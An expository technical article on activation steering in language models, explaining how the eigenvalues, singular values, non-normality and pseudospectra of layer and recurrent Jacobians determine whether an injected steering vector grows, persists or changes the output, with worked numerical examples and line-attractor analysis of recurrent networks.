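# Eigenstructure of recurrent and residual maps as a predictor of how steering signals propagate

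## What is steering, and how does an injected signal travel through a network?

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior while it runs by adding a vector to the numbers the network computes between input and output. The trained weights stay the same. Researchers have used steering to influence how readily language models refuse requests, how often they state falsehoods and how much they flatter the user.

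Later layers transform an injected vector before it reaches the output, and in a network with memory, later time steps transform it too. For small signals, each of these transformations behaves like multiplication by a matrix. We can describe what a matrix does to a vector using its eigenvalues (the factors by which it scales the directions that it maps onto themselves), its singular values (its amplification factors) and its invariant subspaces (sets of directions that a signal, once inside, never leaves). Researchers are still studying how well these quantities predict which injected signals persist, grow or decay in a real network.

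A perturbation is any change to an activation. A steering vector is a perturbation added in order to change the network's behaviour.

### Iteration over depth and over time

Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes on the way from input to output. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, text enters as a series of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model holds one vector of activations for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, that vector has 4,096 entries. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back:

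h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector at layer l, and f is what that layer computes from it. Each layer has its own f, which consists of attention, which copies information from one token's stream to another's, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary.

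Since layers add to the residual stream and do not overwrite it, information stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by adding the negative of what they take in. If we add a steering vector v at some layer, the stream at the last layer differs from that of an unsteered run by exactly v plus the sum of all the changes that v caused in what later layers added. That sum can be much larger than v, or it can cancel v.

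A recurrent network works through a sequence one element at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t))

where x(t) is the input at time t. Both formulas describe an iteration, in which the result of one step is the starting point of the next. The transformer iterates over depth, the recurrent network over time. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, made the connection exact. A residual network (one whose layers add to their input) is a recurrent network if all its layers share the same weights, with an input that arrives only at time zero. An ordinary residual network has different weights in each layer, so the map changes from step to step.

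The recurrent map uses the same weights at every step, but how it changes a perturbation can still depend on the input. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple case, a filter that tracks a hidden position on a ring. While the position is out of view, the filter multiplies its current estimate by a fixed factor with magnitude less than 1. With a factor of 0.9, about 35% of a perturbation to the estimate remains after ten steps without an observation. When the position comes into view, the filter discards the old estimate, along with any remaining perturbation, and starts again from the observation.

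Some architectures, such as the Mamba models in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), have both a residual stream that is updated at each layer and a recurrent state that is updated at each token, so a perturbation can persist in either.

### Making a steering vector and adding it

The most widely used way to compute a steering vector is the difference of means, according to *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025). Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) illustrate it with code safety in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. One runs a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. The steering vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average activation over the safe prompts and μ₋ is the average over the malicious ones. On a new prompt, one replaces the activation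 h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

The recipe is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that language models encode high-level concepts as directions in the space of activations. If it holds, averaging should cancel most of what varies from prompt to prompt and leave the direction of the concept. The result still depends on the choice of negative set. Some experimenters use prompts that express the opposite concept, while others use random prompts that merely lack it. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Turner and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 with a single pair of prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues extended it to many pairs in 2024.

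Experimenters differ more in where they add the vector. They usually choose the layer by testing candidates on held-out data, as *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) notes. A reliable prediction of how signals propagate could shorten that search. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt, in a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contrasts the original single-pair method, which adds the vector at one token position, with the many-pair version, which adds it at every token during generation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also steers every generated token, and scales the vector to the length of that token's activation.

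A steering vector injected once only shifts the starting point of the iteration, while one injected at every step acts as a constant input. In the filter with factor 0.9, one unit added once fades towards zero, but one unit added at every step builds up towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units. A transformer steered at one layer does not accumulate the vector in quite this way, because each token's residual stream receives it once, but attention carries part of the effect from earlier tokens to later ones.

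### Jacobians

The layer Jacobian J is the matrix that gives the change in a layer's output for a very small change in its input. The entry in row i and column j is the change in output coordinate i per unit of change in input coordinate j. Because the stream passes through each layer with something added, J always has the form

J = I + R

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector alone, and R comes from the layer's own computation. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, use this split to keep the effect of the pass-through apart from the effect of what the layer has learned.

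If δ is a small perturbation at the input of layer 1, it becomes approximately J₁δ after that layer and J₂J₁δ after layer 2. The cumulative Jacobian P is the product of all the layer Jacobians from the point of injection onwards, with the earliest on the right because it acts first. For a recurrent network, P is the product over time steps of the derivatives of F with respect to the state. The approximation is good only while the perturbation is small, and many steering vectors are not small.

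Suppose, as an invented example, that the stream has two coordinates. Let J₁ have the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and let J₂ have the rows (1, 0) and (−0.25, 1). Then P = J₂J₁ has the rows (0.5, 2) and (−0.125, 0). The output of interest, say the score of one word, is the second coordinate of the final stream.

| Injected vector | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Final length | Angle turned | Change in output |
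|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 90° | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, −0.125) | 0.52 | 14° | −0.125 |

The vector (0, 1) doubles in length but has no effect on the output, while (1, 0) shrinks by almost half, roughly keeps its direction and moves the output. The order of the layers also matters. If J₂ acted before J₁, the vector (0, 1) would become (2, 0.5) and raise the output by 0.5. J₁ more than doubles the length of (0, 1), even though both of its eigenvalues are 0.5.

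### Size, direction and effect

"The signal persists" can therefore mean that it persists in size (Pv is at least about as long as v), in direction (Pv points roughly the same way as v), or in effect (it still changes the output that matters). The standard measure of effect is the gain, the change in a chosen output per unit of injected vector. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, measure the gain by adding εv before a layer in one run and −εv in another, with ε small, and dividing the difference between the two final scores by 2ε. In the linear approximation, the gain is w·Pv, where the vector w defines the output score.

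Real models show the same separation as the two-dimensional example. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, perturbed the activations at eight successive middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small open language model. They either rotated the activation vectors or changed only their length. Both perturbations were 5 units in size, on activations about 15 to 25 units long. By the last layer, the perturbation from rotation had grown to 123.8 units and the one from changing length to 38.9. Rotation also did more harm to next-word prediction, raising the loss by 3.76, compared with 0.70 for changes of length. But on a test of subject–verb agreement, rotation did much less damage despite its larger final perturbation, reducing accuracy from 89.5% to 87.9%, while changes of length reduced it to 69.1%.

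The growth figures need careful interpretation because the injections continued through all eight layers. From the end of the injections to the last layer, the two kinds of perturbation grew by similar factors, about 3.4 and 3.1, so most of the difference in size arose earlier. The reversal on grammar does not depend on where that difference arose, but it may depend on the architecture, since Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models with another type of normalisation.

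A perturbation can also be present but have almost no effect on the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that, on average, 86% to 94% of a random perturbation lies in directions that do not affect the output to first order. A large perturbation norm at the last layer is therefore weak evidence that the model will behave differently.

Steering vectors that point in different directions can also have similar effects. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, rather than taking differences of means, to improve the mathematical reasoning of two open models. They trained one layer at a time, and vectors at many different layers raised accuracy by similar amounts. To test whether an early vector turns into the later layers' trained vectors as it travels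 through the network, they recorded the shift it caused at each later layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shifts for different tokens stayed loosely clustered around a common direction. Their cosine similarity to the average shift (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was at least 0.8 one layer later and never fell below 0.3. But the shifts soon became almost orthogonal to the later layers' own trained vectors.

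Any claim that eigenstructure predicts propagation therefore has to specify which quantity it predicts. The eigenvalues, singular values or invariant subspaces of the layer Jacobians, or of their product P, might predict the length of Pv, its angle to v, or the gain w·Pv. Predicting the length is not enough to predict the gain, because the gain also depends on w, and the eigenvalues and singular values of P contain no information about w.

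### Weights, Jacobians and averages

The answer also depends on which matrix one analyses, and the literature uses three.

Training fixes the numbers in a weight matrix, so they are the same for every input. An attention head, for instance, always uses the same pair of weight matrices to transform what it copies between tokens. But which tokens it copies from depends on the text, and so do the normalisation and the nonlinear steps in the feed-forward network. A layer's effect on a perturbation therefore depends on the input as well as the weights.

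A Jacobian at one input includes all of this, but only for that input. Researchers differ in how much of the context they let vary. Fernando and Guitchounts pass one token's activation through an isolated copy of each layer, which excludes attention to earlier words. Nettasinghe and Joseph run the whole prompt but hold the other tokens' activations fixed and vary only the last token's. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, trace a perturbation at one token to the final layer, both at that token and at every later token.

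Gurnee and colleagues then average their Jacobians over token positions and a thousand prompts to separate a model's general tendency to put a concept into words from how it uses that concept in one context. An average suits that purpose, but it need not behave like any of the individual Jacobians. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a construction that can be illustrated in two dimensions. Suppose that on half of all prompts the Jacobian multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.1, and on the other half it does the reverse. Each Jacobian scales one direction ten times as much as the other, but the average multiplies both by 0.55 and has no preferred direction. If the sign of the response to a direction flips from prompt to prompt, the average response can even be zero when that direction has a strong effect on every prompt. Ostrow and colleagues also computed 768 Jacobians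 in each of four open language models and found that the singular values of the average differed from those of the individual matrices.

The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. Suppose one prompt doubles a signal at each of two layers and another halves it at each. The products are 4 and 0.25, with a mean of about 2.13, but averaging each layer first and then multiplying gives 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. Nettasinghe and Joseph therefore predict the gain separately for every prompt and average only at the end. Fernando and Guitchounts compute singular values from each sample's Jacobian but eigenvalues from the average Jacobian over 1,000 samples, so those eigenvalues may not describe the map for any single prompt.

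## Which properties of a matrix decide whether a signal grows, persists or dies?

Suppose a recurrent network has the same Jacobian, A, at every time step. A small perturbation s becomes As after one step and Aᵏs after k steps. The singular values of A limit how much s can grow or shrink in one step, and the eigenvalues determine what happens to it when k is very large. In real networks, the relevant k is usually between these extremes.

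### One step and many steps

If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, then Av = λv, and k steps turn v into λᵏv. Most matrices have a complete set of eigenvectors, so any signal is a sum of eigenvectors that evolve independently. Those whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute value eventually dominate. That largest absolute value is the spectral radius, ρ(A). Every signal eventually dies out if ρ(A) is below 1, and almost every signal eventually grows if it is above 1. A real matrix can also have complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs a ± bi. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which the signal rotates while it grows or shrinks, with a long-run growth factor of √(a² + b²) per step.

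The singular value decomposition describes a single application of A:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The input directions vᵢ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions uᵢ. A takes each vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ. The largest singular value σ₁, also written ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which A can multiply a vector's length in one step. But u₁ can point in a different direction from v₁, so the signal that A amplifies most in the first step may not grow much in the second.

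Trefethen and Embree (2005), in *Spectra and Pseudospectra*, give simple bounds for the amplification over k steps:

ρ(A)ᵏ ≤ ‖Aᵏ‖ ≤ ‖A‖ᵏ

The two bounds can be far apart. For example, the matrix A with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8) has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, so every signal eventually decays toward zero. The table shows what happens to two unit signals, one along each axis.

| Step | Length of the signal that began as (1, 0) | Length of the signal that began as (0, 1) |
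|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 10.86 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 13.47 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 12.07 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 5.50 |
| 32 | 0.034 | 1.68 |
| 38 | 0.018 | 0.90 |

The first signal shrinks from the first step. The second grows more than 13-fold by step 6, and after 32 steps, the number of layers in Llama 3.1 8B, it is still longer than at the start. At step 6 the true maximum is 13.5, while the eigenvalue bound is 0.53 and the singular value bound is about 18,000.

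The growth comes from the angle between the eigenvectors. They are (1, 0) and (50, −1), which are only 1.1° apart. To write (0, 1) in terms of them, we need 50 times the first minus the second:

(0, 1) = 50·(1, 0) − (50, −1)

Each piece is about 50 units long, and at the start they almost cancel. The first is then multiplied by 0.9 at each step and the second by 0.8, so they stop cancelling. After k steps the signal is (50(0.9ᵏ − 0.8ᵏ), 0.8ᵏ). *Pseudospectra and the Behavior of Dynamical Systems* (Embree, 2011) explains temporary growth in the same way.

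Even in the long run, the eigenvalue 0.9 sets only the rate of decay. The size of the decaying signal depends on the left eigenvector ℓ, which satisfies ℓᵀA = 0.9ℓᵀ. Here ℓ = (1, 50), scaled so that its product with the eigenvector (1, 0) is 1. The long-run signal is (ℓ·s)·0.9ᵏ·(1, 0), so a unit injected along the second axis leaves 50 times as much signal as a unit injected along the eigenvector. By step 32, the signal injected along the second axis has turned to lie almost exactly along the first.

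### Normal and non-normal matrices

A normal matrix has a complete set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. A real matrix is normal exactly when AᵀA = AAᵀ, so all symmetric matrices are normal. The singular values of a normal matrix are the magnitudes of its eigenvalues, so ‖Aᵏ‖ = ρ(A)ᵏ, and the eigenvalues determine the largest possible growth over any number of steps. For a non-normal matrix, ‖Aᵏ‖ can exceed ρ(A)ᵏ.

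Trefethen and Embree argue that scientists trust eigenvalues because of their success with vibrations and quantum mechanics, where the matrices are normal or nearly so. *Nonnormality and pseudospectra* (Trefethen, 2018) recounts the best-known failure of eigenvalue analysis, which comes from fluid mechanics. Fast flow through a pipe becomes turbulent in practice, even though smooth flow is stable at every speed according to the eigenvalues of the linearized equations. These equations are strongly non-normal, so a small disturbance can grow greatly before it decays, and it may become large enough for nonlinear effects to take over.

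The Schur decomposition separates the eigenvalues of a matrix from its non-normal part:

A = Q(Λ + N)Q*

Here Q changes to new perpendicular coordinates (possibly complex), Q* reverses the change, Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. A is normal exactly when N is zero. N carries signals only from later coordinates to earlier ones, so the first m coordinates form an invariant subspace for every m. The example matrix is already in this form, with the 5 as the only nonzero entry of N. A signal on the first axis therefore stays there, but part of a signal on the second axis moves to the first.

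Embree gives an extreme example, a 20 × 20 matrix with 2s just above the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. All its eigenvalues are zero, and its 20th power is zero. But a unit signal in the last coordinate moves up one coordinate and doubles at each step, reaching 2¹⁹ = 524,288 before it disappears at step 20.

The Henrici departure measures how much of a matrix is in N:

δ(A) = √(‖A‖_F² − Σ|λᵢ|²) / ‖A‖_F

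‖A‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of A, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. The departure is 0 for a normal matrix and 1 for a matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero. For the example it is 0.97.

Embree considers this kind of measure of little use in practice, and it can mislead in both directions. The matrix with rows (0, 0.9) and (0, 0) has a departure of 1 but shrinks every signal. Conversely, Trefethen (1999), in *Computation of Pseudospectra*, examined a 200 × 200 matrix that approximates an equation of the type used in quantum mechanics. Its departure was only about 0.022, but the condition number of its eigenvectors, κ(V), was 2.8 × 10¹². κ(V) is the largest singular value of the matrix V of unit eigenvectors divided by the smallest. It is 1 if the eigenvectors are perpendicular and rises as they come closer to being linearly dependent. It also limits temporary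 growth, since ‖Aᵏ‖ ≤ κ(V)ρ(A)ᵏ. In the two-dimensional example, κ(V) is about 100, which gives a limit of 53 at step 6.

Self-alignment measures how much the input directions that a matrix amplifies most overlap with the output directions it maps them to. It equals ‖V_kᵀU_k‖_F²/k, where the columns of V_k are the k leading input directions and the columns of U_k are the k leading output directions. The value is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same subspace, and about k/d if they are unrelated in d dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts use k = 64 in models with up to 4,096 dimensions, so unrelated directions would give about 0.016 in the largest. The two-dimensional example has a self-alignment of 0.10 with k = 1, compared with 0.5 for unrelated directions.

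### Rotation is a separate property

A matrix that only rotates vectors is normal. Embree's first example of a normal matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), rotates every vector by 45° and lengthens it by a factor of √2. Complex eigenvalues indicate rotation, and a nonzero N indicates non-normality. A matrix can have either property without the other, as these four examples show.

| Rows of the matrix | Eigenvalues | Largest singular value | Henrici departure | Self-alignment (k = 1) | Most amplification after any number of steps |
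|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0), (0, 0.8) | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| (0, −0.9), (0.9, 0) | ±0.9i | 0.9 | 0 | undefined | 0.9 |
| (0.9, 5), (0, 0.8) | 0.9, 0.8 | 5.14 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 13.5 |
| (0, −2), (0.4, 0) | ±0.89i | 2 | 0.78 | 0 | 2 |

The literature sometimes conflates the two. Fernando and Guitchounts write in their main text that self-alignment is 1 for symmetric matrices and about 0.016 for "pure rotators", but their appendix gives 1 for all normal matrices, which include rotations. The appendix is closer to the truth. A pure rotation amplifies every direction equally, so it has no leading directions to compare, and the computed value depends on which singular vectors the software returns. Any other normal matrix has a self-alignment of 1 if its k-th singular value is larger than the next one, however much it turns vectors.

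Low self-alignment, such as the 0.04 that Fernando and Guitchounts measured in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, is therefore evidence of non-normality. Evidence of rotation has to come from the eigenvalues. High self-alignment does not prove that a matrix is normal. If the example matrix were one block of a larger matrix that was otherwise close to zero, the larger matrix would have a self-alignment of 1 with k = 2 and would still amplify some signals 13-fold.

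### Pseudospectra and the Kreiss constant

A small change to the entries of a non-normal matrix can change its eigenvalues a lot. If we replace the zero in the example matrix with 0.004, the eigenvalues become 1 and 0.7, and some signals no longer decay. The diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.8 would need a change of at least 0.1, 25 times as large, to have an eigenvalue of 1.

The ε-pseudospectrum of A is the set of all complex numbers z that become eigenvalues when we add to A some matrix E with ‖E‖ < ε. Equivalently, it is the set of z for which

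‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖ > 1/ε

The matrix (zI − A)⁻¹ is called the resolvent. For a normal matrix, the ε-pseudospectrum consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues. For a non-normal matrix, it extends beyond these discs.

In his 1999 article Trefethen complains that many people take pseudospectra for a way of dealing with rounding errors. He considers them more useful for studying how the original, unchanged matrix behaves. At z = 1, for instance, the resolvent describes what happens if we inject the same vector s at every step. The accumulated signal approaches

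(I + A + A² + …)s = (I − A)⁻¹s

In the example, an input of one unit per step along the second axis builds up to (250, 5), while the one-dimensional filter with factor 0.9 reaches only 10. Trefethen and Embree note that for normal matrices, the strongest response to a steady or oscillating input is 1 divided by the distance in the complex plane from the input's frequency to the nearest eigenvalue. That distance is 0.1 here, so a normal matrix with the same eigenvalues would also reach only 10. The response in the example is about 25 times as large because the matrix is non-normal.

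The Kreiss constant condenses the resolvent into one number that limits temporary growth from both sides. It is the largest value, over all z with |z| > 1, of

(|z| − 1)·‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖

or, if there is no largest value, the limit that it approaches. Its link to growth takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that no power of A ever amplifies a signal by more than M. We can expand the resolvent as a series:

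(zI − A)⁻¹ = (1/z)(I + A/z + A²/z² + …)

Each power of A contributes at most M, so the norm of the whole series is at most

(M/|z|)(1 + 1/|z| + 1/|z|² + …) = M/(|z| − 1)

Multiplying by |z| − 1 shows that the Kreiss constant K(A) cannot exceed M. The upper limit is harder to prove. Together they form the Kreiss matrix theorem, where d is the number of dimensions and e ≈ 2.718:

K(A) ≤ max over k of ‖Aᵏ‖ ≤ e·d·K(A)

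In the two-dimensional example, K(A) is about 8.6, so the peak must lie between 8.6 and 47, and it is 13.5. Trefethen and Embree also give the example of a random 20-by-20 matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero. Its Kreiss constant is 31.3, so the peak must lie between 31.3 and 1,702, and it is a little under 270.

The upper limit was once far weaker. In Kreiss's 1962 theorem, the factor multiplying K(A) was roughly c^(d^d) for a d × d matrix, where c is a constant, according to *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (2019). No factor that grows more slowly than d can work for all matrices. But the matrices that prove this have Kreiss constants that grow with d, as *Operators with small Kreiss constants* (2025) points out, so a tighter limit might be possible for matrices whose Kreiss constant stays fixed. With 4,096 dimensions, the upper limit is more than 11,000 times the lower one.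 In a large network, then, the Kreiss constant can show that some signal must grow by at least a certain factor, but it is little help in estimating how much more the signal might grow.

A normal matrix with no eigenvalue above 1 in size has a Kreiss constant of 1, so the constant is a convenient test for effects that eigenvalues miss. Li (2026) applies it to the attention matrices of language models in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*. But neither the constant nor the pseudospectra fully determine growth. Embree describes two 5×5 matrices, found by Greenbaum and Trefethen, that have the same pseudospectra for every ε, yet one can amplify a signal by a factor of √2 in a single step and the other cannot amplify it at all.

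### When every layer has a different matrix

The theory so far covers powers of one matrix, but each layer of a transformer has its own Jacobian, and the eigenvalues of the separate Jacobians do not determine those of their product. Let J₁ have the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and let J₂ have the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). All the eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, and applying either matrix twice reduces every signal to zero. But J₂J₁ has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 4), so it multiplies a signal on the second axis by 4. Eight such pairs of layers would multiply that signal by 65,536.

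The singular values of the separate layers are not enough to predict growth either. J₁ and J₂ both have a largest singular value of 2, so two such layers can amplify a signal by at most 4. The product J₂J₁ reaches that limit, but J₁J₁ is zero, because J₁ moves the signal from the second axis to the first, which J₂ amplifies and J₁ maps to zero. Fernando and Guitchounts measure how well one layer's outputs match the next layer's inputs with the forward alignment, ‖U_kᵀV_k‖_F²/k, where U_k contains the k leading output directions of the first layer and V_k the k leading input directions of the second. It is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same subspace.

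A normal layer can amplify a signal by at most its spectral radius, so the product of the spectral radii is an upper limit on amplification through a stack of normal layers. This limit does not hold for non-normal layers. For products of attention matrices in three trained language models, Li found that the product of the spectral radii underestimated the surviving signal by seven to eleven orders of magnitude.

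Lyapunov exponents extend the idea of a long-run growth rate to changing matrices. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, define the largest exponent λ by the relation

‖δ(t)‖ ≈ ‖δ(0)‖e^(λt)

where δ(t) is a very small difference between two runs after t steps. A positive exponent means that the difference grows exponentially, and a system with d dimensions has d exponents. In terms of the cumulative Jacobian P, the i-th exponent is the limit, as the number of steps t grows, of (1/t)·ln σᵢ(P). If the matrix is the same at every step, the exponents are simply the logarithms of the sizes of its eigenvalues.

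A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so there is no limit to take, and estimates from a few dozen layers can be misleading. In the two-dimensional example, the true largest exponent is ln 0.9 = −0.105. The estimate is +0.43 after 6 steps and +0.016 after 32, which still has the wrong sign. For a fixed depth, the exponents are just the singular values of P, rescaled. They are more meaningful for recurrent networks, or for the sequence of states a language model passes through as it generates tokens, where the number of steps can be large.

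### What the skip connection changes

In the layer Jacobian J = I + R, the identity I comes from the skip connection, which carries the residual stream unchanged past the layer. If Rv = μv, then Jv = (1 + μ)v, so adding the identity keeps the eigenvectors of R and adds 1 to each eigenvalue.

A layer that writes nothing therefore has eigenvalues of 1 and preserves every signal. A layer weakens a signal along an eigenvector only if it writes something that opposes the signal, with μ inside the circle of radius 1 around −1. If μ is purely imaginary, the layer writes at right angles to the signal, which makes the signal longer. Even when the matrix is normal, a layer with μ = ±0.5i multiplies the signal's length by about 1.12, and 32 such layers multiply it by about 35.

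There is no equally simple rule for singular values. Suppose all the singular values of R are 1. Then those of J are all 2 if R is the identity, all √2 if R is a rotation by 90°, and all 0 if R is minus the identity. The only general limit is that adding the identity changes each singular value by at most 1.

The skip connection leaves the non-normal part of the layer unchanged, because J and R have the same N in their Schur decompositions, but it makes that part harder to detect. Suppose that a layer adds half of the stream's second coordinate to the first. R has the rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0) and a Henrici departure of 1, while J has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) and a departure of only 0.33. Although both eigenvalues of J are 1, as they would be if signals persisted unchanged, 32 copies of this layer turn (0, 1) into (16, 1). A large identity term can also raise the self-alignment of J, so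 Fernando and Guitchounts report that of R separately.

### The gain formula

Everything up to this point describes how large a signal becomes. Its effect on an output is the gain, c·Ps (written w·Pv earlier), where P is the cumulative Jacobian, s the steering vector and c the output direction. We write P in terms of its singular values and apply it to s:

P = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Ps = Σ σᵢ(vᵢ·s)uᵢ

Taking the product of this vector with c gives the formula:

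gain = c·Ps = Σ σᵢ(c·uᵢ)(vᵢ·s)

Each term has three factors: the amplification σᵢ, how strongly the output depends on the direction in which the signal lands, and how much of the steering vector lies along the amplified direction. If any factor is close to zero, the term contributes almost nothing. Terms can also have opposite signs and cancel.

Applying the example matrix six times gives a matrix P whose largest singular value is 13.48. P's leading input direction lies almost exactly along the second axis, and its leading output direction lies almost exactly along the first.

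| Steering vector s | Output direction c | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 13.46 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.26 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.53 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

All four gains come from the same matrix, with the same eigenvalues and singular values.

In high dimensions, randomly chosen vectors usually have both kinds of mismatch. The dot product of a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions with any fixed unit vector is typically about 1/64 in magnitude. If both s and c are random, the product of the two factors is typically about 1/4,096, so a direction that P amplifies 1,000-fold contributes only about 0.24 to the gain. Steering vectors and output directions are not random, so how well they match the amplified directions has to be measured.

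The formula also gives the best steering vector for a chosen output. Since c·Ps = (Pᵀc)·s, the unit vector with the largest gain points along

Pᵀc = Σ σᵢ(c·uᵢ)vᵢ

which is the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation. It is a mixture of the input directions, weighted by amplification and by how strongly the output reads each one. It coincides with the most amplified direction v₁ only if the output reads u₁ and none of the other amplified directions.

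The two are more likely to be close when P has a low effective rank. To compute the effective rank, we divide each squared singular value by their sum to get shares pᵢ, then take exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). If r directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the result is r. The matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8) has an effective rank of about 1.006, so almost every input ends up along one output direction. But an output that depends only weakly on that direction still receives little of the amplification. In the second row of the table, the dot product of c with the leading output direction is only about 0.02, so a 13-fold amplification leaves a gain of 0.26.

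Amplification also depends on how we measure length. If we express the second coordinate of the example in units 50 times smaller, the matrix has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.8) and is nearly normal. Its eigenvalues stay the same, but its largest singular value falls from 5.14 to about 0.92, so it cannot amplify any signal. Embree therefore advises using whichever measure of length is physically relevant. The residual stream has no obvious physical measure, and most researchers use ordinary Euclidean length. The gain c·Ps does not depend on the choice of units, because the changes to s, P and c cancel.

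## Do eigenvalues predict what persists when the same map is applied repeatedly?

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, which is close to applying one matrix repeatedly, the case eigenvalues describe best. But the network is nonlinear, so its Jacobian changes with the state, and the eigenvalues may differ from one step to the next. To get around this, researchers usually look for states that barely change between steps.

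### Fixed points and linearisation

A fixed point h* is a state that the network maps to itself when it receives no input, so F(h*, 0) = h*. If the network receives no input and its state stays near h*, the deviation from h* after t steps is approximately J^t times the initial deviation, where J is the Jacobian at h*.

Sussillo and Barak set out a general method for finding such points in their 2013 article *Opening the Black Box*. The method searches for states at which the network moves as little as possible in one step. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, minimise

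q(h) = ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²/N

where N is the number of units in the network. They start from many states that the trained network visited during its task, freeze the weights and adjust h by gradient descent. If q reaches zero, h is a fixed point. If q is merely tiny, h is a slow point, where the state drifts so little that the linear description holds for many steps.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to decide whether a text was positive or negative. They used three datasets, the largest with 500,000 Yelp reviews. For each kind of network, they found about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸.

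### Line attractors and the selection vector

The 500 points lay along a single curve, which ran in the direction the network uses to compute its output. Such a curve is called a line attractor because nearby states move towards it and states on it stay where they are. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line and negative words the other, so its position served as a running tally.

The linear theory explains how one word contributes. A word x that arrives k steps before the end of the review changes the final state by approximately

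Σ λₐᵏ (ℓₐ·Bx) rₐ

Here B is the derivative of F with respect to the input, so Bx is the immediate change to the state. The vectors rₐ and ℓₐ are the right and left eigenvectors of J for the eigenvalue λₐ, scaled so that ℓₐ·rₐ = 1. As before, ℓₐ determines how much of the input enters each term, and the state stores that amount along rₐ.

An eigenvalue λ corresponds to a time constant of 1/|ln|λ||, the number of steps after which about 37% of a signal remains. In an LSTM (a gated recurrent network) trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, equivalent to an eigenvalue of 0.999. The next two had time constants of around 100 words, equivalent to 0.99. Over an average review of about 175 words, the slowest direction keeps 84% of a signal and the next two keep 17% each. Most other directions lose their signal within a few words.

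How much of an injected vector lasts therefore depends on its projection on ℓ₁, the left eigenvector whose eigenvalue is near 1. The vector's angle to the line attractor can be a poor guide. For example, a hypothetical Jacobian with rows (1, 2) and (0, 0.5) has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. The line attractor runs along r₁ = (1, 0), and ℓ₁ = (1, 4).

| Injected vector | Angle to the line attractor | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After many steps |
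|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (4, −1) | 14° | (2, −0.5) | (1, −0.25) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 90° | (2, 0.5) | (3, 0.25) | (4, 0) |

The vector (4, −1) disappears even though it points almost along the line, while (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the line, leaves a component along it four times the vector's original length.

Subtracting the average final state for negative reviews from the average for positive ones gives a vector mostly along r₁, because the network stores its tally there. Injecting one unit along r₁ leaves one unit, compared with ‖ℓ₁‖ units for the same injection along ℓ₁, where ‖ℓ₁‖ is at least 1 and is 4.12 in the example. In a non-normal network, a difference of means can therefore be an inefficient steering direction even when it accurately describes where information is stored.

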